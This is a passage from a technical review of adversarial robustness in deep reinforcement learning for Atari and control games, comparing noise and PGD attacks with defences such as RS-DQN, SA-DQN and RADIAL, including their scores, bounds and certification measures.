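| CartPole | random | 0.1 | 28.6 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
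| CartPole | worst-case | 0.05 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 75.6 |
| CartPole | worst-case | 0.1 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 70.6 |

These figures allow a rough check of the square-root argument. CartPole has four inputs, so worst-case noise should be only about twice as effective as random noise, and the two do similar harm to DQN at equal sizes. In Breakout, DQN collapses under random noise of 0.05 and under worst-case noise a fiftieth as large. However, the appendix gives the worst-case sizes for Breakout as 0.005 and 0.01, ten times the values in the tables. If the appendix is right, the factor of 50 is only 5. Qbert has no such discrepancy, and worst-case noise does slightly more damage there than random noise ten times as large.

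The check is only approximate in any case, because the argument applies to a fixed network and these networks were still learning. Three steps of PGD also may not find the worst-case frame.

Sun and colleagues attribute DQN's collapse to its loss function. DQN minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the target, and the gradient of this loss grows with the error, so a badly distorted frame can produce a very large update. C51 divides possible returns into bins and learns a probability for each. Sun and colleagues prove that the gradient of C51's loss has a fixed upper limit, however strong the noise.

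The proof does not fully fit the results. It covers C51 and not QR-DQN, but in Breakout under the stronger worst-case noise, QR-DQN scored higher than it did without noise, while C51 kept only 6% of its score. Sun and colleagues suggest that a little noise can improve exploration, which would explain scores above 100% of the noise-free level. With three runs, some of these results may also be due to luck.

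In the main experiments, the agent sees a noisy version of the current frame, but the learning target uses a clean version of the next one. When Sun and colleagues added noise to both frames in Breakout, training was the most stable of the arrangements they tried. A faulty camera would disturb both frames, so the table may overstate the harm that sensor noise does during training.

### Black-outs, frozen frames and changes of noise type

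Yang and colleagues also trained agents under interference, but theirs came and went. Each observation had a fixed chance of being altered, between 10% and 50%. They used four kinds of interference:

- Gaussian noise as variable as the observations themselves
- an FGSM perturbation
- a black-out, which sets every input to zero
- a frozen frame, which repeats the previous observation

Yang and colleagues tested on CartPole, a version of CartPole with image input, a banana-collecting game and LunarLander. None of these is an Atari console game, although they call LunarLander an Atari environment.

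In CartPole, where 195 points count as solving the task, a DQN averaged 115 points over the four kinds of interference when they affected 10% of observations, 69 at 20%, and 19 at 50%. Yang and colleagues' agent, CIQ, still solved the task at 30% and averaged 113 points at 50%. During training, CIQ receives labels that mark which observations were altered. It learns to predict these labels and uses separate output layers for altered and clean input. A simulator can supply the labels automatically, but for a real camera somebody would have to provide them.

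At an interference rate of 20%, a DQN trained and tested with the same interference scored 86 points with black-outs, 67 with Gaussian noise, 62 with frozen frames and 43 with FGSM. Black-outs did the least harm, even though they remove all the information, because an input of zeros is easy to recognise. The network also received four consecutive observations together, so it could often use the earlier ones, which an agent that sees only a single frame could not do.

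Yang and colleagues also measured how often the DQN took the same action as it would have on clean observations. With 30% of observations altered, the actions matched on about 70% of steps under Gaussian noise and 1.2% under FGSM. The 1.2% figure looks too low because, with four observations per input, about 24% of inputs should contain no altered observation, and on those the two actions must match.

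Resistance to one kind of interference carried over only partly to others. CIQ trained on Gaussian noise scored 195 when tested on the same noise and 165 when tested on FGSM. When trained on black-outs, it scored 121 under FGSM. Kos and Song had seen something similar in Pong, where retraining with enough random noise made their A3C agent resist some FGSM perturbations. Training on noise can evidently give some protection against attacks, but neither result shows that it would work against a stronger attack such as PGD.

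### Are value-based agents more fragile?

The 2017 attacks made DQN look easier to fool than policy-based agents. Such and colleagues found a similar pattern with random noise, where value-based agents lost a larger share of their score, but they warn that these agents also scored higher without noise. If a value-based agent drops from 10,000 points to 5,000 and a policy-based agent from 2,000 to 1,800, the first loses half its score and the second a tenth, but the first still plays far better. High scores may also depend on precise timing, which noise easily disrupts, while a crude strategy depends on it less. A fair test would compare agents that start from equal scores. Such and colleagues had saved versions of their agents at human-level performance and planned to use them for this comparison.

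The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that dividing agents into value-based and policy-based families is too coarse. Among three value-based agents trained on Breakout with random noise of 0.05, DQN lost its score entirely, while QR-DQN kept 73% and C51 kept 89%. Policy-based training can also fail. Soft actor-critic, which learns a policy along with a value estimate, kept almost none of its score on a simulated four-legged robot under worst-case noise of 0.02, while a version with a C51-style value estimate kept 74%. On a second robot task, the two versions were about equal at the lowest noise level. How an agent learns its values seems to matter at least as much as whether it picks actions directly from them, but this evidence comes from noise during training, and the pattern may not hold for agents that have already been trained.

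Few newer measurements could settle the question. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two policy-gradient methods with DQN and QR-DQN in Breakout, using ten agents per algorithm, but it changes the colours of the bricks and score display instead of adding noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) replaces the frame with an unrelated photograph whenever the agent chooses an added idle action. This tests whether a novelty-seeking agent gets distracted while learning. The paper's method lost less than 5% of its score in Space Invaders and UpNDown.

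In the closest recent work on Gaussian noise, *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents on Freeway, BankHeist and a one-round version of Pong. They added noise of about 13 and 26 grey levels during training to obtain guaranteed scores. They did not include policy-based agents or RoadRunner.

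## How four games and a budget of 1/255 became the standard test, 2017–2020

Early in 2017, Behzadan and Munir expected that retraining a DQN on perturbed frames would not protect it. In December they tried it and found it helped somewhat. Two stronger defences followed, RS-DQN in 2019 and SA-DQN in 2020. Most later papers adopted the test used to evaluate them, which consisted of Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner and allowed each pixel to change by at most one grey level.

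### Training on attacked frames

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. While the network is learning, the experimenter computes harmful perturbations and adds them to its training frames. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir took DQN agents that had nearly finished learning Breakout or Pong and began perturbing their training frames with FGSM at a budget of 0.004. When each frame had a 20% or 40% chance of being perturbed, the agents' scores fell and then recovered. At 80% or 100%, the scores did not recover before the experiment ended.

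Behzadan and Munir attribute the delayed recovery to the agent's memory of recorded play. When the attack begins, that memory consists almost entirely of clean frames, and the network can adapt only after enough perturbed frames have accumulated.

Without the attack, the recovered agents played almost as well as before. Under FGSM on every frame, they scored higher than agents trained without attacks. Agents that explored by making random moves also held up better than those that explored through random changes to their network weights. But the protection was modest. Zhang and colleagues reported that the Pong score rose from −21 to −5, which is still a clear loss to the computer opponent. The test also used the same weak one-step attack as the training.

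Adversarial training works better for image classifiers than for DQNs, plausibly because a classifier's labels come with its training data. A picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" however the attacker changes the pixels. A DQN computes its learning target from its own estimate for the next frame, so perturbing that frame distorts the target, and training then copies the error into the Q-values.

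### RS-DQN: a student that copies the Q-network

Fischer, Mirman and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by splitting the two tasks between two networks. In their Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), a Q-network learns action values in the usual way, and a student network of the same design learns to choose the Q-network's action even when the frame is perturbed. The student plays the game in the final test and also during training, when its play fills the replay memory.

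Training lowers the same cross-entropy loss that attackers try to raise, computed here from the student's scores. The system perturbs the frame with one step of PGD against the student. The Q-network receives only unperturbed frames, and its highest-valued action is the label. The Q-network must learn from another network's play, but Q-learning can do this if the play includes enough random exploration.

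Fischer and colleagues also built a version that allows proofs of robustness. It passes the whole set of permitted frames through the student at once, instead of a single perturbed frame. Each pixel enters as an interval, and each layer computes new intervals from the ones it receives. For example, if a unit computes $2x-3y$, where $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is at least $2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1$ and at most $2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9$. At the last layer, every action has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the chosen action is above the highest score of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. Training rewards the student for this separation. The weight on the interval loss starts at zero and grows from frame 500,000 until training ends at frame 4 million.

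The tests covered the four games that later became standard, plus Boxing. Each score is an average over 15 episodes. The attack used four steps of PGD with a budget of 0.004, or 1.02 grey levels.

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | RS-DQN, clean | RS-DQN, attacked | Provable RS-DQN, clean | Provable RS-DQN, mean safe budget (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
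| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 | 154 | 1.37 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 | 5,167 | 1.23 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 | 90.5 | 1.38 |

The student trained on PGD frames lost little of its clean score under attack, except in Boxing, where it lost about a quarter, and RoadRunner, where it lost about a fifth. The provable version gave up more performance for its guarantee in Pong, where its clean score dropped to 5.1.

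For the last column, Fischer and colleagues searched at each frame for the largest budget at which the intervals still proved the action safe, then averaged these budgets over frames. For an undefended DQN, the average was 0.001 grey levels or less. They treat an average above 1 as proof that the agent withstands a change of one grey level. An average of 1.08 doesn't prove this, because the proof could still fail at 1 on many frames.

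Two features of this experiment make its numbers hard to compare with later ones. The attack perturbed the agent's whole stack of four frames afresh at every decision. The same frame could therefore look different to the agent from one decision to the next, which would not happen with a faulty camera. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing single frames would fit the setting better, and say they perturbed the stack because it is more efficient. The undefended agents were also weak in two of the games. In BankHeist, the undefended agent scored 222, less than a third of the human score of 753, so RS-DQN was tested there against a baseline that had not learned the game well.

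Fischer and colleagues trained another set of agents under an attack that reinforced the action the agent already preferred, so training seemed to go well while the agent came to depend on the perturbation. RS-DQN agents trained this way scored 18.1 in Pong, 32.5 in Freeway, 191 in BankHeist and 5,753 in RoadRunner when attacked again at test time. Zhang and colleagues copied these four figures into their comparison, and later papers repeat them as the RS-DQN result. The figures understate the defence in RoadRunner, where the agent trained without an attack kept 9,293 points, and overstate it in the other three games.

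### From changed actions to lost reward

Zhang and colleagues began by extending the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a game, which consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds a set $B(s)$ of frames that the agent may see in place of $s$. An adversary picks a frame from this set, using a rule that depends only on the current state and does not change over time.

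The older partially observable Markov decision process also models agents with imperfect sensors, but it draws observations from a fixed probability distribution, so very bad readings are rare. In an SA-MDP, the worst permitted reading can occur at every step.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the most harmful adversary obeys its own Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

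Against an agent that always takes the highest-value action, the strongest adversary works out which actions it could trigger with some permitted frame, follows each to its long-run consequences, and triggers the worst. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding this adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's actions are frames and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A computer can solve this problem exactly for a handful of states but not for Atari screens. PGD is a substitute that takes little computation and considers only the current decision. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder still, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a best policy does not always exist.

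They do prove a limit on how much an attack can cost:

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

The left side is the largest loss of value in any state. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the agent's action probabilities on the altered frame differ from those on the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perturbations that barely change the agent's actions can therefore have little effect on its reward.

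The constant is too large for the bound to be useful for a DQN. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800. But discounted rewards always add up to between −100 and 100, since $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. For a DQN, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound is trivially 0 if no perturbation can change the action in any state, and about 19,800 if the action can change in even one state. The bound is more informative for agents whose action probabilities shift gradually.

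The theorem supports the training goal that Zhang and colleagues chose, which is to keep the highest-value action the same on every permitted frame, but it does not predict how a DQN will score. The goal is stricter than necessary, since Lin and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a minority of decisions accounts for most of the damage.

### The penalty in SA-DQN

SA-DQN has a single network and adds a penalty to its ordinary loss:

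$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*),\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the network ranks highest on the true frame, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The inner expression is the largest lead that any other action can gain over $a^*$ on any permitted frame. If it is positive, some perturbation changes the agent's action. Training pushes it down until $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ on every permitted frame.

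Suppose $c$ is 0.1. If another action's Q-value can rise 0.03 above that of $a^*$, the penalty is 0.03. If the closest any other action can come is 0.05 below, the penalty is −0.05, and training still acts to widen the gap. Once every other action stays at least 0.1 below, the penalty is constant at −0.1 and no longer affects the weights. The hinge penalty is named for this flat part, which stops the network from inflating the gaps between its Q-values without limit.

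The full loss is the usual Bellman error plus $\kappa\mathcal R(\theta)$. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for $\kappa$. The Bellman error uses only clean frames, so perturbations do not corrupt the learning targets as they can in adversarial training. As in RS-DQN, the label comes from the clean frame, but here the network being trained produces it.

The penalty makes the agent stick to its choice, good or bad. This would be harmful early in training, when most choices are poor, so Zhang and colleagues left the penalty out for the first 1.5 million steps. They then raised the training budget from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million steps and kept it there for the last 500,000.

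The difficult part is the maximum over $\hat s$, because nobody can check every permitted frame. Zhang and colleagues solve it in two ways.

One method, PGD, finds a harmful frame, and the penalty uses the rival's lead on that frame. The search may miss a worse frame, so the penalty may be too low.

The other is convex relaxation, which computes a number $u_a(s)$ that the rival's lead cannot exceed on any permitted frame:

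$$Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\le u_a(s)\quad\text{for all }\hat s\in B(s)$$

Training uses $u_a(s)$ in the penalty instead of the true maximum. The penalty may be too high, but reducing it also limits the true maximum.

Plain intervals, as in the provable RS-DQN, give such a number with the least computation, but they are loose. Suppose two units both output the value of one pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. Tighter methods describe each unit's output by straight-line limits that depend on the pixels, so that the two copies cancel. The network's units are not linear, because each passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The relaxation replaces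 this bend with straight lines. If the input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, for instance, the output is never more than $(x+1)/2$.

Zhang and colleagues found that interval bounds alone were too inaccurate and could make training unstable, so they combined them with tighter bounds. On a single graphics card, a standard DQN took about 15 hours to train, while SA-DQN took about 40 with a gradient search and about 50 with convex relaxation.

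### The 2020 protocol and its scores

Zhang and colleagues dropped Boxing and kept the other four games. They also changed most of the other settings.

| | Behzadan and Munir | Fischer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout, Pong | the four, plus Boxing | the four |
| Training length | until near convergence, then under attack | 4 million frames | 6 million frames |
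| Input | four stacked frames | four stacked frames | one frame |
| Test budget | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1/255 (0.0039) |
| Main attack | FGSM | 4-step PGD | 10-step PGD |
| Episodes per score | – | 15 | 50 |

The budget barely changed in these three years. Fischer and colleagues had described 0.004 as roughly one step of an 8-bit pixel value, and Zhang and colleagues used exactly one step, 1/255. But with the same budget per pixel, an agent that sees four frames can have about four times as much total change in its input as one that sees a single frame.

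The attack perturbs every frame in ten steps, starting from the true frame and moving each pixel by a tenth of the budget at each step. A pixel reaches the edge of the permitted range only if its gradient points the same way at all ten steps. The 50-step version moves each pixel by a fiftieth of the budget at each step, so it follows the gradient more closely, but it also starts from the true frame and can move a pixel no further.

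These are the average scores, with ten PGD steps for every attacked agent except RS-DQN, which faced four:

| Agent | Frames | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | clean | 21.0 | 34.0 | 1,308 | 45,534 |
| | attacked | −21.0 | 0.0 | 56 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | clean | 10.1 | 25.4 | 1,126 | 22,944 |
| | attacked | −21.0 | 0.0 | 9 | 14 |
| RS-DQN | clean | 19.7 | 32.9 | 239 | 12,107 |
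| | attacked | 18.1 | 32.5 | 191 | 5,753 |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | clean | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,245 | 34,032 |
| | attacked | 21.0 | 23.7 | 1,006 | 20,402 |
| SA-DQN (convex) | clean | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 | 44,638 |
| | attacked | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232 | 44,732 |

A change of one grey level lowered the standard DQN's score from perfect to the worst possible in Pong, and to zero in Freeway and RoadRunner. SA-DQN with convex relaxation had no measurable loss in any of the games. Its average RoadRunner score rose by 94 points under attack, but this is well within the uncertainty of roughly 1,100 points, since single-episode scores vary by about 8,000 and the average covers 50 episodes. Increasing the attack from 10 PGD steps to 50 did no more damage.

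Zhang and colleagues' results for adversarial training contradict the earlier, more hopeful ones. They attacked half of the training frames, and the resulting agents played worse on clean frames and were no more robust to attack. The 50% rate may be part of the reason, since Behzadan and Munir's agents had recovered at 40% but not at 80%. The stronger attack used in testing probably also contributed.

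Much of SA-DQN's large advantage over RS-DQN in BankHeist and RoadRunner comes from better basic training. In RoadRunner, the RS-DQN agent trained without an attack kept 9,293 points, or 99% of what Fischer and colleagues' own undefended DQN scored on clean frames. SA-DQN kept 98% by the same measure. In BankHeist, SA-DQN still leads on this measure, with 94% against 55% for the RS-DQN agent trained without an attack and 86% for the one in the table.

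SA-DQN trained with PGD did worse under attack than the convex version in every game but Pong, although it trained against the same kind of search that the test used. This is probably because PGD corrects the network on one harmful frame at a time, while the convex version's bound covers all permitted frames together.

For the simulated robot tasks in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 11 agents per task and compared medians, because results vary so much between training runs. The Atari table gives only the spread between episodes, so it does not show how often a newly trained SA-DQN would do as well.

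### What the action certification rate covers

Convex relaxation also provides a measure that does not depend on any attack. If $u_a(s)\le0$ for every rival action $a$, no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action on that frame. The action certification rate (ACR) is the share of frames in the test episodes where this holds. For SA-DQN (convex), it was 1.000 in Pong and Freeway, 0.984 in BankHeist and 0.475 in RoadRunner. Every other agent that Zhang and colleagues measured had an ACR of 0 in every game.

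A certified frame is safe, but an uncertified one may be safe too. SA-DQN (PGD), for example, had an ACR of 0 in Pong but still won every point under attack. The bounds are tight mainly for networks trained with them, so the ACR depends on how well a network suits the bounding method as well as on how robust it is. It also depends on which frames the agent encounters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang et al., 2021) reports an ACR of 0.602 for SA-DQN in RoadRunner, compared with the original 0.475.

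An ACR of exactly 1 also guarantees the score, because if no action can change, the whole episode runs as it would on clean frames. The guarantee holds only for the starting positions tested, and Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can check every possible start. An agent that ignored the screen would also get an ACR of 1, which matters for Freeway.

The guarantee on the score disappears quickly once the ACR falls below 1. Suppose a BankHeist episode has 1,000 decisions. At an ACR of 0.984, 16 of them are uncertified. If each allows two possible actions, finding the lowest possible score means playing out $2^{16}=65{,}536$ versions of the episode, and each changed action leads to new frames that may also be uncertified. At RoadRunner's ACR of 0.475, the count is $2^{525}$, a number with 159 digits. For RoadRunner, the evidence of robustness is that PGD failed to find harmful frames.

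### Why these games stayed

Neither Fischer and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues explain their choice of games. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers picked them because they are easy for Q-learning agents. They say this when comparing their value-based agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method, which failed to learn Freeway at all.

Their guess fits the short training runs. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 6 million frames because they lacked computing power, according to *SA-DQN*, the code page that accompanies their paper, and experimenters with that limit need games that an agent can learn quickly. The guess fits Pong and Freeway better than BankHeist and RoadRunner. Fischer and colleagues' agents never got far in BankHeist, and Zhang and colleagues' agents learned it reliably only after the team cut the learning rate to about a sixth of its value in the other games.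 For RoadRunner, which they cite on the code page as an example of a game that is hard to train on, Zhang and colleagues had to update SA-DQN's frozen copy of the network every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000.

It is easier to document why the games stayed in use. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same four games and the same 10-step attack on every frame so that their scores could be compared with earlier ones. The code page makes such comparisons easy by offering trained agents for download and a one-line command to run the attack or compute the ACR. A researcher who chose different games would have to retrain every rival method, at up to 50 hours per agent.

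At a budget of 1/255, later methods could show little improvement. Under attack, SA-DQN (convex) fell short of a standard DQN's clean score by four points in Freeway, about 6% in BankHeist and an amount within the margin of error in RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also attacked their agents at budgets of 3/255 and 5/255, where SA-DQN does much worse in some of the games.

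## Larger budgets and worst-case scores, 2021–2022

Oikarinen and colleagues raised the test budget to five grey levels and computed a worst-case score that does not depend on how well an attack searches. They also proposed a defence, RADIAL (from "robust adversarial loss"), whose penalty depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### How RADIAL weighs possible mistakes

Like the provable RS-DQN, RADIAL-DQN uses interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper bounds, $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ and $\overline{Q}(s,a)$, on each action's Q-value. In a dueling network, only the advantage stream affects the choice of action, so RADIAL computes intervals for that stream alone and adds the state value from the clean frame.

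Where the chosen action's interval overlaps with another, a perturbation may be able to change the choice, so training tries to reduce the overlap. But some overlaps matter more than others. Two actions of nearly equal value can swap places at little cost, so RADIAL multiplies each overlap by the difference in value between the two actions. Write $a$ for the action the agent took, $y$ for another action, and $d_y=\max\{0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\}$ for the amount by which $y$ is worse on the clean frame. The penalty is

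$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{y} d_y\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_y\Big\}.$$

The term $\tfrac12 d_y$ is a safety margin, so training must keep the two intervals apart by at least half the difference between the clean values. The full loss is 0.8 times the ordinary DQN loss plus 0.2 times this penalty.

Suppose a Pong agent rates "up" at 1.0, "stay" at 0.9 and "down" at 0.2, and perturbations can move each value by up to 0.3 either way. "Up" can then fall to 0.7 while "stay" rises to 1.2, an overlap of 0.5. Adding the margin of 0.05 gives 0.55, and multiplying by the 0.1 difference between the two original ratings gives a penalty of 0.055. "Down" can rise only to 0.5, so it can never overtake "up", but the margin requires a gap of 0.4 and the actual gap is 0.2. Multiplying the shortfall of 0.2 by the rating difference of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.16. The larger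 penalty therefore applies to "down", the action that would do the most harm.

With the same intervals, SA-DQN's penalty would be 0.5, all from "stay". The penalty depends only on the largest lead that any rival action can gain, regardless of that action's value. The margin is also fixed. Zhang and colleagues call it a small positive constant, but according to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN requires a gap of 1, which is large compared with typical differences between Q-values. To meet this margin in the example, the Q-value of "stay" would have to be at least 1 below that of "up", although the true difference is 0.1. This requirement distorts the Q-values. In a Freeway episode that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward.

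RADIAL's performance is sensitive to its margin. In RoadRunner, reducing the margin from a half to a quarter of the value difference cut the clean score from 44,495 to 20,385. Raising it to three quarters left the agent stuck at a single low score.

RADIAL's penalty also works with the loose bounds that plain intervals give. When the researchers trained SA-DQN with these bounds, it scored 0 in BankHeist even on clean frames. Using loose bounds saves time. A RADIAL agent took 17 hours to train in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

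### Scores at four budgets

Each score below is the average of 20 runs. The attack is the usual ten-step PGD on every frame, and both defences were trained with a budget of 1/255. The last column gives the greedy worst-case reward (GWC), which is explained later.

| Game | Agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | GWC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 | −21.0 |
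| | A3C, undefended | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.85 | −21.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 21.0 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 | 30.0 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.25 |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | A3C, undefended | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 | 0.5 |
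| | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 | 1,196.5 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348.0 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | A3C, undefended | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

SA-DQN and RADIAL lose almost none of their score at a budget of 1/255, but their scores diverge in two games at larger budgets. In Pong, SA-DQN still wins every point at 3/255 but loses nearly every point at 5/255, while RADIAL keeps a perfect score. In RoadRunner at 5/255, RADIAL keeps 54% of its clean score and SA-DQN keeps 7%.

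RADIAL leads SA-DQN in Freeway and BankHeist because its clean scores are higher. At a budget of 5/255, it keeps 88% of its clean score in both games, while SA-DQN keeps 92% in Freeway and 91% in BankHeist. Longer training may explain part of RADIAL's advantage in clean scores. Oikarinen and colleagues took standard DQNs that Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps and trained them with RADIAL for another 4.5 million. SA-DQN also trained with its penalty for 4.5 million steps, but had only 1.5 million steps of standard training before that.

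The PGD results held up well when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the released SA-DQN and RADIAL agents over 50 episodes in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. In RoadRunner under PGD at 5/255, SA-DQN scored 3,074 and RADIAL scored 23,248. The researchers also used a second attack, MinBest, which minimises the probability of the agent's preferred action. Under MinBest at 5/255, RADIAL scored 733 in BankHeist, compared with 1,093 under PGD, and its Pong score, which was perfect under PGD, dropped to 4.9.

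### Why the undefended A3C agent held up

PGD noise of 1/255, or one grey level, hardly affected the undefended A3C agent in the three games it had learned (all but Freeway). It kept 99% of its score in BankHeist and 90% in RoadRunner, where the standard DQN lost almost all of its score. At 3/255, the A3C agent kept only 48% in BankHeist and 9% in RoadRunner.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why their A3C agent was more robust than their DQN. First, the A3C network, unlike the DQN, has max-pooling layers. These keep only the largest value in each small block, so many small changes never reach the later layers. Second, during training A3C draws its actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, so it gets practice in recovering from an occasional odd move, and an untargeted attack mostly causes odd moves.

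Evidence from other experiments favours the first reason. In 2017, Huang and colleagues gave their A3C agents the same network design as their DQNs, and these agents did lose points under a weaker attack and a smaller budget. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) attacked an undefended agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C that also draws its actions at random. The agent's BankHeist score fell from 1,228 to 67 at 1/255, so random actions in training are evidently not enough to protect an agent. Training the same A3C agent with and without pooling would test the explanation directly, but Oikarinen and colleagues report no such comparison.

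RADIAL training also works for A3C. In RoadRunner, the RADIAL-A3C agent scored 34,825 on clean frames and 31,545 under perturbations of 5/255, where RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820. An agent with a lower clean score can therefore be the better choice if large perturbations are likely.

### Greedy and absolute worst-case reward

The action certification rate (ACR) does not depend on an attack, but it measures how many of the agent's actions stay unchanged, not how many points the agent scores. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a measure in points that accounts for every perturbation within the budget.

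The most thorough version is the absolute worst-case reward (AWC). At each frame, one computes the interval of every action and lists the actions that the intervals cannot rule out:

$$\Gamma(s)=\Big\{i:\ \overline{Q}(s,i)\ \ge\ \max_j\underline{Q}(s,j)\Big\}$$

In the Pong example, the highest of the lower ends is 0.7, for "up". "Stay" can reach 1.2, so it remains on the list, while "down" can reach only 0.5 and drops out. The computation then plays out every action on the list and repeats the process at each later frame. The AWC is the lowest total over all branches. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, no attacker within the budget can push the score below the AWC. A full game usually has far too many branches to compute it.

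The greedy worst-case reward is the total reward along a single branch, so computing it takes one playthrough. At each frame, the agent has to take the listed action with the lowest Q-value, which is "stay" in the example.

GWC can be lower or higher than the true worst-case score. It can be too low because the intervals are wider than the real range of Q-values, so the list may include actions that no permitted frame would trigger. It can be too high because Q-values estimate the return if the agent plays well afterwards, and the action with the lowest Q-value may not do the most damage when the attack continues.

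Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy shortcut (GWC) with the exhaustive search (AWC) on a problem small enough for both. They tested whether a RADIAL agent in Freeway earns its first point within 80 frames, or about five seconds of play. At 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 grey levels, GWC and AWC agreed on every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed on 37 of 40, and GWC was too high on the other three. ACR matched AWC less closely than GWC did.

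This evidence is encouraging but limited. The check involved a single point in Freeway, which has only three actions, while RoadRunner has 18 actions and long episodes in which an early mistake can affect play much later. Both measures also start from the same intervals, so their agreement does not show that the intervals are tight.

GWC is most useful when it is high. In Pong at 1/255, the bounds leave about a tenth of RADIAL's frames uncertified, but RADIAL never loses a point even when it takes the worst action the bounds allow at each of those frames. RADIAL would rank below SA-DQN there on ACR alone.

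A low GWC is harder to interpret. At 1/255, SA-DQN scores 44,300 in RoadRunner under PGD, but its GWC is 0. About 40% of its frames are uncertified, and the agent scores nothing if it makes the worst move the bounds don't rule out on each of them. There may be harmful perturbations that PGD fails to find, or the intervals may be too loose for this network, so that they include many moves that could never happen.

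Liang and colleagues attacked SA-DQN with PA-AD, in which the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's total reward. At 1/255, PA-AD reduced the RoadRunner score to 38,432, about 14% below the clean score and a larger drop than PGD caused. The true worst case for SA-DQN could be anywhere from 0 to roughly 38,000, and the loose intervals probably account for much of that gap.

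The undefended A3C agent shows the same gap, winning every Pong point under PGD at 1/255 but getting a GWC of −21. Its bounds are almost certainly loose, because nothing in its training kept them tight.

### When an attack raises the score

Some scores in the table rise under attack. RADIAL's average Freeway score goes from 33.2 on clean frames to 33.4 at 3/255, and the RADIAL-A3C agent scores higher in RoadRunner at 5/255 than at 3/255.

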